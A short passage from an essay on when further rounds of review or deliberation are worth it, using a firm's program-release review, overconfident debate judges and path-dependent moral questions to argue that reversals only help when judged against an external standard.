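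The rule also relies on the evaluator's confidence. If the firm felt 98% sure when it should have been 90% sure, it would take three rejections in a row to change its mind, and it would release the program without any review. The debate judges who stopped early were also overconfident, so they may have made a similar mistake.

A high chance of reversal doesn't justify continuing either, unless the new verdict is likely to be better. A reviewer who flipped a coin would reverse half of all verdicts without improving them on average. Judging whether a verdict is better requires some standard other than the latest verdict. The firm has one, since the program will eventually work or fail. With a path-dependent moral question, there may be no such test, and each process's verdict may count as an improvement by that process's own standards. Someone must then choose a process before the rule can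 determine how much another round is worth, and must justify that choice on other grounds, such as fairness to the people affected.
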